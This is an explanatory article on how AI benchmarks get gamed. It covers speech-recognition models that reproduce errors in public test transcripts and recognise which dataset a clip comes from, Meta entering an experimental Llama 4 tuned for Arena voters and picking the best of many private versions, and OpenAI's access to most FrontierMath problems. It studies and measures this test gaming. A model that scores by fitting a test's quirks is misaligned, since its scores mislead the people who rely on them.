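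Appen (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B as the best model on the private sets, with an error rate of 8.46%, followed by AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro at 8.81% and Zoom's Scribe at 9.12%. On the public sets in March, the three had scored 5.76%, 6.21% and 5.47%. IBM's Granite Speech 4.1, the public leader in May with 5.33%, isn't among the top three on the private sets, so its error rate there must be at least 3.8 points higher than on the public sets, compared with 2.7 points higher for Qwen. When a visitor includes the private sets in the overall average, Zoom rises three places to first and Granite drops one.

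Appen concludes that the private sets identify models whose public scores overstate how well they generalise. The figures fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if Qwen were better at conversation and unfamiliar accents. The public and private sets were not drawn at random from the same pool of recordings, and the private sets contain a lot of the kinds of speech that models transcribe poorly.

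### Copying a transcript's errors

The public recordings themselves can also reveal a model's tuning, if the model writes something that is in the reference transcript but not in the audio. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, by six researchers at the voice AI company Hume, uses this idea to test 11 open models, mainly on VoxPopuli (speeches in the European Parliament) and partly on LibriSpeech (audiobooks). Both are among the leaderboard's public test sets.

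VoxPopuli's reference transcripts contain many errors. To find them, the researchers had four of the models transcribe the test recordings and looked for places where all four agreed with each other but not with the reference. They found 1,113 such places, in 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. People had already corrected some of the same transcripts for the company Artificial Analysis, and 93% of the errors found this way also appeared among those corrections.

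The researchers then counted how often each model wrote the erroneous version. When scoring one of the four models that had flagged errors, they used only errors flagged by the other three, because otherwise it would automatically have scored zero. They also downloaded recordings of speeches given in the Parliament in June 2026, after the end of every model's training data, and prepared them the same way as the originals.

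| Model | Errors copied, VoxPopuli | Errors copied, found by people | Errors copied, new speeches | VoxPopuli with 8 seconds of conversation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 52% | 12% | 6% |
| NVIDIA Canary-Qwen | 23% | 41% | 15% | 5% |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.1 | 21% | 42% | 12% | 20% |
| Boson AI Higgs-Audio | 21% | 39% | 17% | 3% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 19% | 38% | 19% | 5% |
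| NVIDIA Parakeet | 18% | 38% | 12% | 6% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| Moonshine | 6% | 14% | 10% | 4% |
| Mistral Voxtral | 4% | 9% | 13% | 3% |
| Moonshot Kimi-Audio | 3% | 7% | 14% | 4% |
| OpenAI Whisper | 2% | 8% | 7% | 2% |

The six models that copied the most of the test's errors also had the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, while all the others had 6.5% or more. Four of the five models that copied the fewest errors were used to find them, which might have favoured those models, but Whisper was not used and copied the fewest of all. The ranking is also nearly the same for the errors that people found.

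The six models copied 22% of errors on VoxPopuli on average, and the other five copied 5%. On the new speeches the difference was much smaller, with averages of about 15% and 11%. Some matches with a faulty reference are expected even there, because the four models are sometimes wrong when the reference is right, and because some errors are easy to make. Phi-4 is an exception among the six, since it copied as much on the new speeches as on the old.

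Copying the errors improves a model's score modestly. If 3% of the reference words are wrong, copying 22% of the errors instead of 5% lowers the word error rate on VoxPopuli by about half a point. The two groups are at least 0.7 points apart, so the six probably have another advantage too, either better transcription or tuning that this probe doesn't detect. In an average over eight test sets, a model that copied 30% of VoxPopuli's errors would score about 0.1 points better than one that copied none. The models at the top of the leaderboard are about that far apart, so a single faulty test set could move a model up one place.

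### Silenced numbers and spellings that sound the same

The researchers also silenced numbers in the recordings. If a speaker mentions "50 international experts" and the "50" is silenced, a faithful model should leave it out. They also silenced a little extra audio on each side of the number and every other mention of it in the clip. On LibriSpeech, some of the models with the best scores still wrote the correct number in 30–40% of cases. On VoxPopuli, Cohere's model did so in 27% of cases, and in 36% of the cases where the number was hardest to guess from the text.

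A model might simply guess a number from the sentence. To allow for this, the researchers compared the probability that a model gives the number $r$ when it gets the clip with the number cut out, $x$, with the probability it gives when the whole clip is silent, $x_\varnothing$. In both cases they supplied the surrounding text:

$$\lambda(r) = \frac{\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x_\varnothing)}{\text{number of characters in } r}$$

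A positive $\lambda$ means the rest of the audio made the missing number more likely. For Cohere's model, $\lambda$ was 1.52 on the original recordings and 0.54 when a stock synthetic voice read the same sentences. For a number of four characters, such as 2011, that difference makes the right answer about 50 times as likely on the original recording as on the synthetic one. Whisper's $\lambda$ rose from 0.70 to 1.01, so synthetic speech doesn't lower $\lambda$ by itself.

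This evidence is weaker than the evidence from copied errors. Cohere's model supplied 18.5% of the silenced numbers on VoxPopuli and 7.4% on the new speeches, but none of the other five models' rates differed by more than about 3 points between the two. The high rates on LibriSpeech may also be partly due to models having read the books as text.

The researchers' third probe was spelling. VoxPopuli's transcripts always have "Mr" and LibriSpeech's always have "Mister", though the two sound the same. The researchers measured how often each model matched the reference for each spelling, and took the lower figure as its score. A model that always writes "Mr" scores 0%, and one that chooses at random scores at most about 50%. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird report in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50%, and some reached roughly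 90%. Within LibriSpeech, some transcripts have "any one" and others "anyone", depending on the book, and eight models matched the transcript's spelling more than half the time.

The leaderboard standardises spelling before it scores a transcript, so some of this switching may not affect the ranking. The switching matters mainly as a sign that the models can identify which dataset a recording belongs to.

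### The same words in another voice

VoxPopuli's transcripts regularly leave out the thanks when members open a speech. In one clip the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript has only "Mr President", and six of the 11 models also left out the thanks. Lebryk and colleagues then generated the full sentence in synthetic voices. Five models left out the thanks when the voice was a clone of the original speaker's. Only Phi-4 did so with a clone of a speaker from the new Parliament recordings, and none did with a stock voice.

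Similar comparisons across the whole set of errors gave broadly the same result. The words were identical each time, so the wording can't have caused the difference. Poor synthetic speech is also an unlikely cause, because the clones of VoxPopuli's speakers were just as synthetic and still triggered the copying. For these larger comparisons, the researchers cloned a different VoxPopuli speaker from the one in the original clip, so the copying didn't depend on one particular recording. The remaining explanation is something in the sound that VoxPopuli's recordings share, which could be the voices, or traces of the microphones and the chamber that the cloning carried over.

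Adding unrelated audio had a similar effect. When the researchers put eight seconds of ordinary conversation after a VoxPopuli clip, five of the six models almost stopped copying its errors, as the last column of the table shows. Eight seconds of another VoxPopuli clip made no difference. When they added VoxPopuli audio instead of conversation to sentences in the new speakers' cloned voices, copying was 4 to 10 points higher in the same five models. The added audio contains no information about the disputed words, only clues to where the recording might come from.

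The models could often recognize the right words even when they didn't transcribe them. Phi-4 never transcribed the opening thanks in the clips tested, but when asked to translate the speech into Spanish, it included them 61% of the time.

The researchers also looked for the dataset signal inside the models. They compared a model's internal activity on clips followed by VoxPopuli audio with its activity on the same clips followed by other speech, and averaged the difference. When they removed that component, copying fell from 30% to 4% in Cohere's model, from 23% to 2% in Canary-Qwen and from 18% to 1% in Parakeet. Removing a random component had no effect. Error rates measured against the corrected transcripts fell by 25–40%, so copying had made the transcription of these clips worse. The method worked only partly on Granite and not at all on Phi-4.

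### Was it intended?

None of this shows how the models came to repeat the tests' mistakes. VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech both come with training recordings that developers are free to use, and a model trained on them would pick up their conventions. If VoxPopuli's training transcripts leave out the opening thanks, a model will learn to leave them out whenever a recording sounds like VoxPopuli. This could happen without leaked test answers or any intention to cheat. It would also fit what is publicly known about the training data. Most of the models that copied a lot were trained on less than a million hours of speech, while Qwen3-ASR was trained on 40 million, so VoxPopuli could easily have made up a larger share of those models' training data.

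The silenced numbers are harder to explain this way, since each number is specific to one clip. A model could have memorised the number by training on the test transcripts. But the speaker's voice might also help a model guess a year, if that politician sat in the Parliament for only one term. The researchers found some evidence against one kind of leak. In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training recordings, yet the six models copied slightly fewer errors for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%).

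A developer could also have trained several versions and kept the one with the best leaderboard score, without knowing that it scored well partly by repeating the test's errors. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to see the training data and know how the developer chose the released version.

The Hume researchers advise against splitting a dataset purely at random into training and test sets, because the recordings in both can share the same faults. They recommend splitting by date or speaker. NIST's 1998 rules separated the sets by date, but the same programmes could appear in both, so a system could still have learned a programme's sound and its transcribers' habits.

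Several of the companies involved stand to gain from doubts about public tests. Appen and DataoceanAI sell recordings, and Hume has its own benchmark. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) introduced that benchmark a month before the full study and used early results from the probes to argue that existing tests fall short. Lebryk and colleagues, who include a Hugging Face employee, recommend both Hume's benchmark and the Open ASR Leaderboard because both have held-out recordings. The leaderboard also has ties to the companies it ranks, since three of the researchers behind Srivastav's paper work at NVIDIA, which had 18 of the 86 systems in March.

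The probes are easier to check than most claims by companies with a stake in the results. Hume didn't make any of the 11 models, it has published its code, and anyone can listen to the VoxPopuli clips and compare them with the transcripts. Hugging Face has added a "Benchmark fitting" page to the leaderboard that shows results on copied errors and spelling for every ranked model.

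## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: choosing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by visitors' votes. The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types any question she likes, so there are no fixed questions or transcripts for a model to memorise. The site sends her question to two models picked largely at random. She sees their answers side by side, without the models' names, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after she has voted, and votes cast after that don't affect the ranking.

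Developers therefore can't see the test in advance or choose weak opponents. But they can enter several versions of a model and keep the best one, tune models to what voters like, and train them on questions that earlier voters asked.

The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for comparing things two at a time. Each model $i$ has a strength $\pi_i$, and the chance that a voter prefers it to model $j$ is

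$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Here $R$ is the same strength on a logarithmic scale, as in chess ratings. If one model has a rating of 1300 and another 1200, the first should win $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or 64%, of their decisive votes. With a lead of only 10 points, it should win 51.4%. A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so two models that have never met can be compared through shared opponents.

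### Meta's experimental Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released an open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, and promoted it with a second-place Arena ranking that came from an unreleased "experimental chat version". When Arena's operators tested the released model, it ranked 32nd, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports.

The operators published more than 2,000 of the contests involving the experimental version, which gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers," the operators said, adding that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference.

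Meta's label included the word "Experimental", and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. Meta told The Verge that it tries out many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, also denied a separate allegation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". Wohnig and colleagues repeat a version of that allegation involving paraphrased questions, but the Arena result doesn't depend on it, because the Arena has no fixed test set.

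The released model was stronger than its 32nd place suggests. *Llama 4 Maverick*, by Epoch AI, ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch tracked at the time on an index combining many benchmarks. Rating differences on the Arena were often tiny, and Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below some older models.

### The best of 27

At the end of April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the Arena before launching Llama 4, not counting another 16 in the Arena's separate ranking for image understanding. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. Between January and March, they had collected about 5,800 contests, including anonymous models' answers to questions about their identity. They counted 10 private versions from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from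 any university. Developers could withdraw a version and keep its score private.

Suppose the 27 versions are equally good, so that their ratings differ only because different people voted on different questions. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about 2.0 standard errors above their true rating. The gap is 0.56 standard errors for the better of two versions, 1.54 for the best of 10 and 2.25 for the best of 50.

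Picking the best of many versions inflates the rating more when each version has fewer votes. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's share of wins has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The best of 27 equally good versions would be rated about 13 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, it would be rated about 22 points too high.

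Real versions differ in quality too. Call the standard deviation of their true ratings $\tau$, the standard error of each measured rating $\sigma$, and the multiplier $m$, which is 2.0 for 27 versions. If the true ratings follow a normal curve, the winner's measured rating is on average $m\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above the average version. The part due to luck is

$$\text{inflation} = \frac{m\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

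With a standard error of 10 points, this gives:

| Spread of true ratings ($\tau$) | Winner's measured lead over the average version | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

When the versions differ more, a developer gains more by choosing among them, and less of that gain is due to luck. In the last row, 36 of the 45 points would remain however many new votes came in. A competitor that entered one typical version would miss out on all 45 points at first and on 36 permanently. A "real" gain here means only that Arena voters prefer the chosen version, which may be no better at anything else.

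Singh and colleagues tried to measure the effect by entering their own models. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who keeps the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. The gap between the two 32B versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference.

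The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulation's result depends on a spread of ratings that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points calculated above for equally good versions. To gain 100 points from 10 versions, a developer would need their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance produces with thousands of votes.

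LMArena added that the luck fades as new people vote on the released model, and that any larger gain must come from a better model. The luck does fade, which is an advantage over a fixed test set, where a lucky fit to the items stays in the score. But if 3,000 old votes still count alongside 3,000 new ones, half of the lucky gain remains. Even the full lucky gain was too small to lift Maverick from 32nd place to second, so most of that difference must have come from the customisation.

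### Who sees the questions

A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question that voters put to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This is partly because the site showed some companies' models far more often. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all contests, while Reka's models never exceeded 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Private testing also brings in data. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

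LMArena disputed one of the shares, saying that open models accounted for 40.9% of the Arena, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, Singh and colleagues' figure is 38.6%.

Old questions are useful to a developer because voters ask some of them again. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 500 questions of ArenaHard, a fixed benchmark built from difficult Arena questions.

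| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that this figure doesn't apply to the Arena, because ArenaHard is a static test with no human voters. ArenaHard scores closely follow Arena rankings across models, with a correlation of 98.6%, but a model trained on Arena data might do better with GPT-4o as the judge than with human voters. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data helps a model on the Arena, but it doesn't show by how much.

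Singh and colleagues also conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains are specific to the Arena. MMLU is a poor test of this because a model can become much better at answering people's questions without learning more of the facts in a multiple-choice exam. A set of conversations from outside the Arena would have been a better test.

### Rules old and new

LMArena denied having an unstated policy that favoured large companies. It said that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It added that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, including image models, which was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier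 rules hadn't made this clear.

The operators had also stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. This answer disappointed Willison (2025) in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, because a company can use the scores to choose which model to release. He wanted each leading model to have a footnote giving the number of versions tested and their results.

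The operators have since changed several rules, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* and its policy pages record:

- In July 2025 they strengthened two existing filters. One limits how often the most repeated questions count, which removes about 10% of votes, and the other removes conversations in which a visitor tries to find out a model's name. They also improved the weighting that makes up for some models appearing more often than others.
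- Since September 2025 they have marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was on the site anonymously before its release, until enough new votes come in. They had first planned to do this only if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once.
- Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy of April 2026, requires a developer that wants a score before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.
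- Arena now keeps a public list of models it has retired from contests.

The third rule deals directly with what Meta did, but the selection effect remains. The newer policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of versions tested at a time, for example to three. The policy does neither, and it doesn't require the footnote that Willison wanted. Arena also has a financial interest in good relations with developers because it earns its money by selling them evaluations.

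### Is pleasing voters an improvement?

New voters with new questions preferred the experimental Maverick, and probably would have continued to. Customisation therefore didn't inflate its Arena rating in the strict sense, because the gain wouldn't have disappeared on unseen questions. But the customisation was still benchmark-specific optimisation if readers took second place as a sign of how well the model reasons or programs, as many surely did.

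Arena has an option called style control that tries to separate style from content. It adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula, estimates how much voters favour each, and removes that advantage from the ratings. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth. The method can correct too little, because it doesn't account for a flattering tone, or too much, because some long answers win by containing more useful information.

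Surge AI, which sells data for training models, argues that voters reward confident presentation over accuracy. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer attributed an invented line to Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. The 52% is not an error rate, because disagreement about which answer is nicer to read isn't evidence of a mistake. Surge also has an interest in making volunteers' votes look bad. But the Dorothy example points to a real weakness in this kind of voting, because people often ask about things they don't know and so can't tell when an answer is wrong.

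*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) points out that a single ranking treats users as if they all wanted the same thing, although they differ in how much explanation they like and how many errors they tolerate. A developer that tunes its model to the average voter may make it worse for a programmer who wants a few lines of code and no emoticons.

A clearer layout or a friendlier tone is an improvement if customers get the version that voters preferred and its answers are no less accurate. Anyone who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model from the experimental Maverick that voters saw. Arena votes alone also can't show whether the preferred version's answers are just as accurate.

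### Stricter voters and retired models

Voters' standards have also changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models that hadn't changed. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters, tracked by network address, grew stricter over time, and newcomers in 2024 were stricter from their first recorded vote. The rise also appeared among easy English questions, so harder questions don't seem to explain it.

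Voters' satisfaction did not rise between May 2023 and August 2024, as the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%. Yet Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from the end of that period would score 78% against a typical one from the start, a lead of about 220 rating points. In pairs of unchanged models, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, so stricter voting did little to distort the ratings that year. But comparing unchanged models can't show how much of the 220 points came from newer models being better tuned for voters.

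Retiring old models makes comparisons over time less certain. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the operators had listed only 47 as retired. The mix of questions also changed. For example, the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that was unusually good at Russian would keep a rating based mostly on questions in English.

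Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task and found that retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. They gave the models extreme strengths and weaknesses, with one beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. Real models probably differ less sharply, so the ratings of retired models may be only slightly off.

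## FrontierMath: a hidden test whose funder could see most of the questions

Visitors to Chatbot Arena often can't tell whether the answer to a hard question is right. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research non-profit Epoch AI, has much harder questions, but a program can check the answers. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the test, and Epoch has published only twelve of them to keep developers from training on the rest.

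The original version of FrontierMath had 350 problems. The 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate mathematics to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The 50 in Tier 4 are research-level and can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A model may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. The answer is typically a large integer or a complicated symbolic expression, so guessing almost never works.

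### What OpenAI paid for

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its model o3 and claimed a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2.0%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts. Epoch had presented the benchmark in November without mentioning OpenAI. It revealed on the day of the o3 announcement that OpenAI had supported the work, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). The following month it gave the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

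- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout of about 50 that Epoch was still finalising.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it couldn't give the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. It asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

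More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems under confidentiality agreements, and many didn't know who was paying. Carina Hong reported that six of them didn't know OpenAI had exclusive access. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, though not which one, and Epoch told only some of them. Epoch's representative Tamay Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness.

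Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. One contributor replied that even a written promise would offer little reassurance, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it and developers often don't notice what they are training on. A promise not to train on the problems would also still let OpenAI use the answers to choose among versions of a model, which its competitors couldn't do with FrontierMath.

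Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. In April 2025, the released o3 scored only about 10% in independent tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for such differences: OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing per problem, or an early set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. Memorised answers probably don't explain the gap, since they would have helped in both tests.

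### The withheld problems

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes the final division of the problems between what OpenAI has and what Epoch withholds. Of the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI has all the questions and 237 of the solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 53 solutions. Of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 with their solutions, and Epoch withholds both the questions and solutions for the other 20.

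The Tier 4 holdout is the better protected of the two. A developer that has a question but not its answer can ask a strong model to solve it many times and treat the most common result as correct. This becomes easier as models improve.

Epoch's account of the agreement gives no rule for choosing the withheld problems, and the choice in Tiers 1 to 3 was probably not random. If OpenAI scored o3 on the early set of 180 problems, it must have had the answers to them. The 53 withheld problems would then have to come from those Epoch added later, which could be harder or easier than the early ones.

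Even so, the division is a rough natural experiment. If access to the answers helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the shared problems than on the withheld ones. Epoch published both scores for three successive models. The GPT-5 Pro figures below count problems solved in at least one of two runs.

| Model and tier | Shared with OpenAI | Withheld | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
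| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 | 7.5 |

In Tier 4, all three models did worse on the problems OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there is "no evidence of over-fitting". That is true, but access to the answers can hardly have lowered the scores, so the withheld problems were probably easier. By an exact test for small samples, chance would produce a split as uneven as GPT-5.2 Pro's about 3 times in 100, and as uneven as GPT-5.4 Pro's about 7 times in 100. The two results are not independent, since successive models tend to solve the same problems. If the withheld problems were easier by 40 points, access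 could have added 10 points to the score on the shared problems and that score would still be 30 points lower.

GPT-5.4 Pro's result on Tiers 1 to 3 points the other way, but chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more between the shared and withheld problems about one time in six. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports scores on these tiers of 50.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 43.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, whose developer had no access. A real 10-point advantage on the shared problems would account for that lead, but the withheld problems might also have been harder for Claude.

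Scores for Claude or Gemini on the same two groups of problems would help settle this. Anthropic and Google did not have the answers, so Epoch could subtract any gap between the two groups in their models' scores from the gap in OpenAI's. Epoch's posts on these records give the split only for OpenAI's models. Publishing it for the others would take little work and reveal no questions.

With so few problems, Epoch can detect only a very large effect. For a four-in-five chance of detection at the usual significance threshold, an effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. That is about 21 points in Tiers 1 to 3 and about 40 in Tier 4. To have the same chance of detecting a 5-point effect, Epoch would need nearly 1,600 problems in each group, which is hardly feasible when experts have to write every one.

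There is better evidence about the pace of improvement, which didn't depend on having the answers. From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, the number of solved Tier 4 problems slightly more than doubled in both groups, from 3 to 7 among the shared problems and from 5 to 11 among the withheld ones. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem written by Joel Hass, he proposed a harder version, and the model solved that too.

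### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After mathematicians checked them, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and 5 removed ones in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. These 147 problems make up 42% of the original 350.

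Epoch had badly underestimated the error rate. It put the rate at 7% when it launched the benchmark, and used 10% as a cautious figure in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). In that analysis, which covers Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by at least one model. It estimated that this share would level off below 70% with repeated attempts, and after allowing for errors it judged about 20% of the problems to be out of the models' reach. But 43% of the problems in those tiers turned out to need correction or removal. Many of the problems that had looked too hard were therefore probably faulty.

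The errors lasted partly because the problems were secret. Anyone can read a disputed SWE-bench task and argue about its tests, but almost nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI could read FrontierMath. Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that someone will notice an error in it, though. One of the public sample problems, from a set dated February 2025, contained an error that Epoch fixed only in January 2026, although several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as worded.

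The errors also weaken the comparison of shared and withheld problems. If the 28 shared Tier 4 problems contained more faulty ones than the 20 withheld, every model would have scored lower on them. Epoch could repeat the comparison on the corrected set. It could also use the old errors to test for memorisation, as the Hume researchers did with VoxPopuli's faulty transcripts. A model that had learned the old answer key would tend to repeat its wrong answers. If OpenAI's models did this more often than Google's or Anthropic's on the shared problems, but not on the withheld ones, that would be much stronger evidence than a 10-point gap. The comparison with competitors is necessary because a model can also make the same mistake as the problem's author without having seen the key.

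Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* quotes Epoch's announcement that scores rose on the corrected set while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Part of any rise from an old score to a new one therefore comes from corrections to the test. Epoch has rescored some earlier models, which allows a fairer comparison.

### A nearly perfect score

In September 2026 OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. The software company Vellum reproduces OpenAI's more exact figures for the corrected set: 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. These percentages correspond to solving 40, 36 and 30 of the 41 unpublished problems.

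At this level, the gap between shared and withheld problems can no longer show whether access to the answers helped OpenAI. Astra failed only one problem, so its scores on the two groups can differ by at most 8 points regardless of any help. Even an advantage that had added 15 points to an earlier model's score could not be detected this way.

But the same ceiling makes Astra's ability easier to establish. Epoch removed seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 withheld ones should remain. Astra failed only one problem in total, so even if that was a withheld one, it solved at least 92% of those remaining (12 of 13). OpenAI never received the withheld problems from Epoch, though its servers had processed the questions when Epoch tested earlier models. Inflation could have made earlier scores appear some months sooner, but it can't explain most of the rise to 97.6%.

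Fable 5.1's score supports this, because Anthropic had no access to the solutions. Astra leads it by only four problems. If Astra solved everything that Fable 5.1 did and four more, two equally good models would produce a result that one-sided by chance one time in eight. Tier 4 therefore can't reliably separate the two, whatever OpenAI gained from its access. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, argued on Epoch AI's podcast that a saturated test is still informative because it reduces uncertainty about what models can do. The scores here do reduce uncertainty about how capable the models are, but they don't show how much access helped.

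### Who should hold a hidden test?

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into its content (the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules) and its design (what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so). They analyse the choice between publishing and hiding the content as a game in which the evaluator moves first. The evaluator sets a scoring rule $f$, and the developer then chooses how to adapt its model. If $x$ stands for that choice and $c(x)$ for its cost, the developer picks

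$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,[f(x) - c(x)]$$

When a benchmark's answers are public, the easiest way to raise a model's score is to train it to memorise them, but hiding the answers may make general improvement the easiest way. In related work that Truong and colleagues review, Braverman and Garg (2020) define the efficiency of a scoring rule as its accuracy minus the effort participants put into adapting to it. They prove that the most efficient rule needs some randomness. A hidden test whose questions change between runs has this randomness, because the same model can get a different score each time.

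These results depend on their assumptions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that an open test can be better if developers respond to it by really improving their models. Their game also puts the evaluator and the developer on opposite sides, but OpenAI had paid FrontierMath's evaluator, owned the benchmark and held most of the answers. Secrecy therefore protected the benchmark only against the other leading developers, who had none of the answers.

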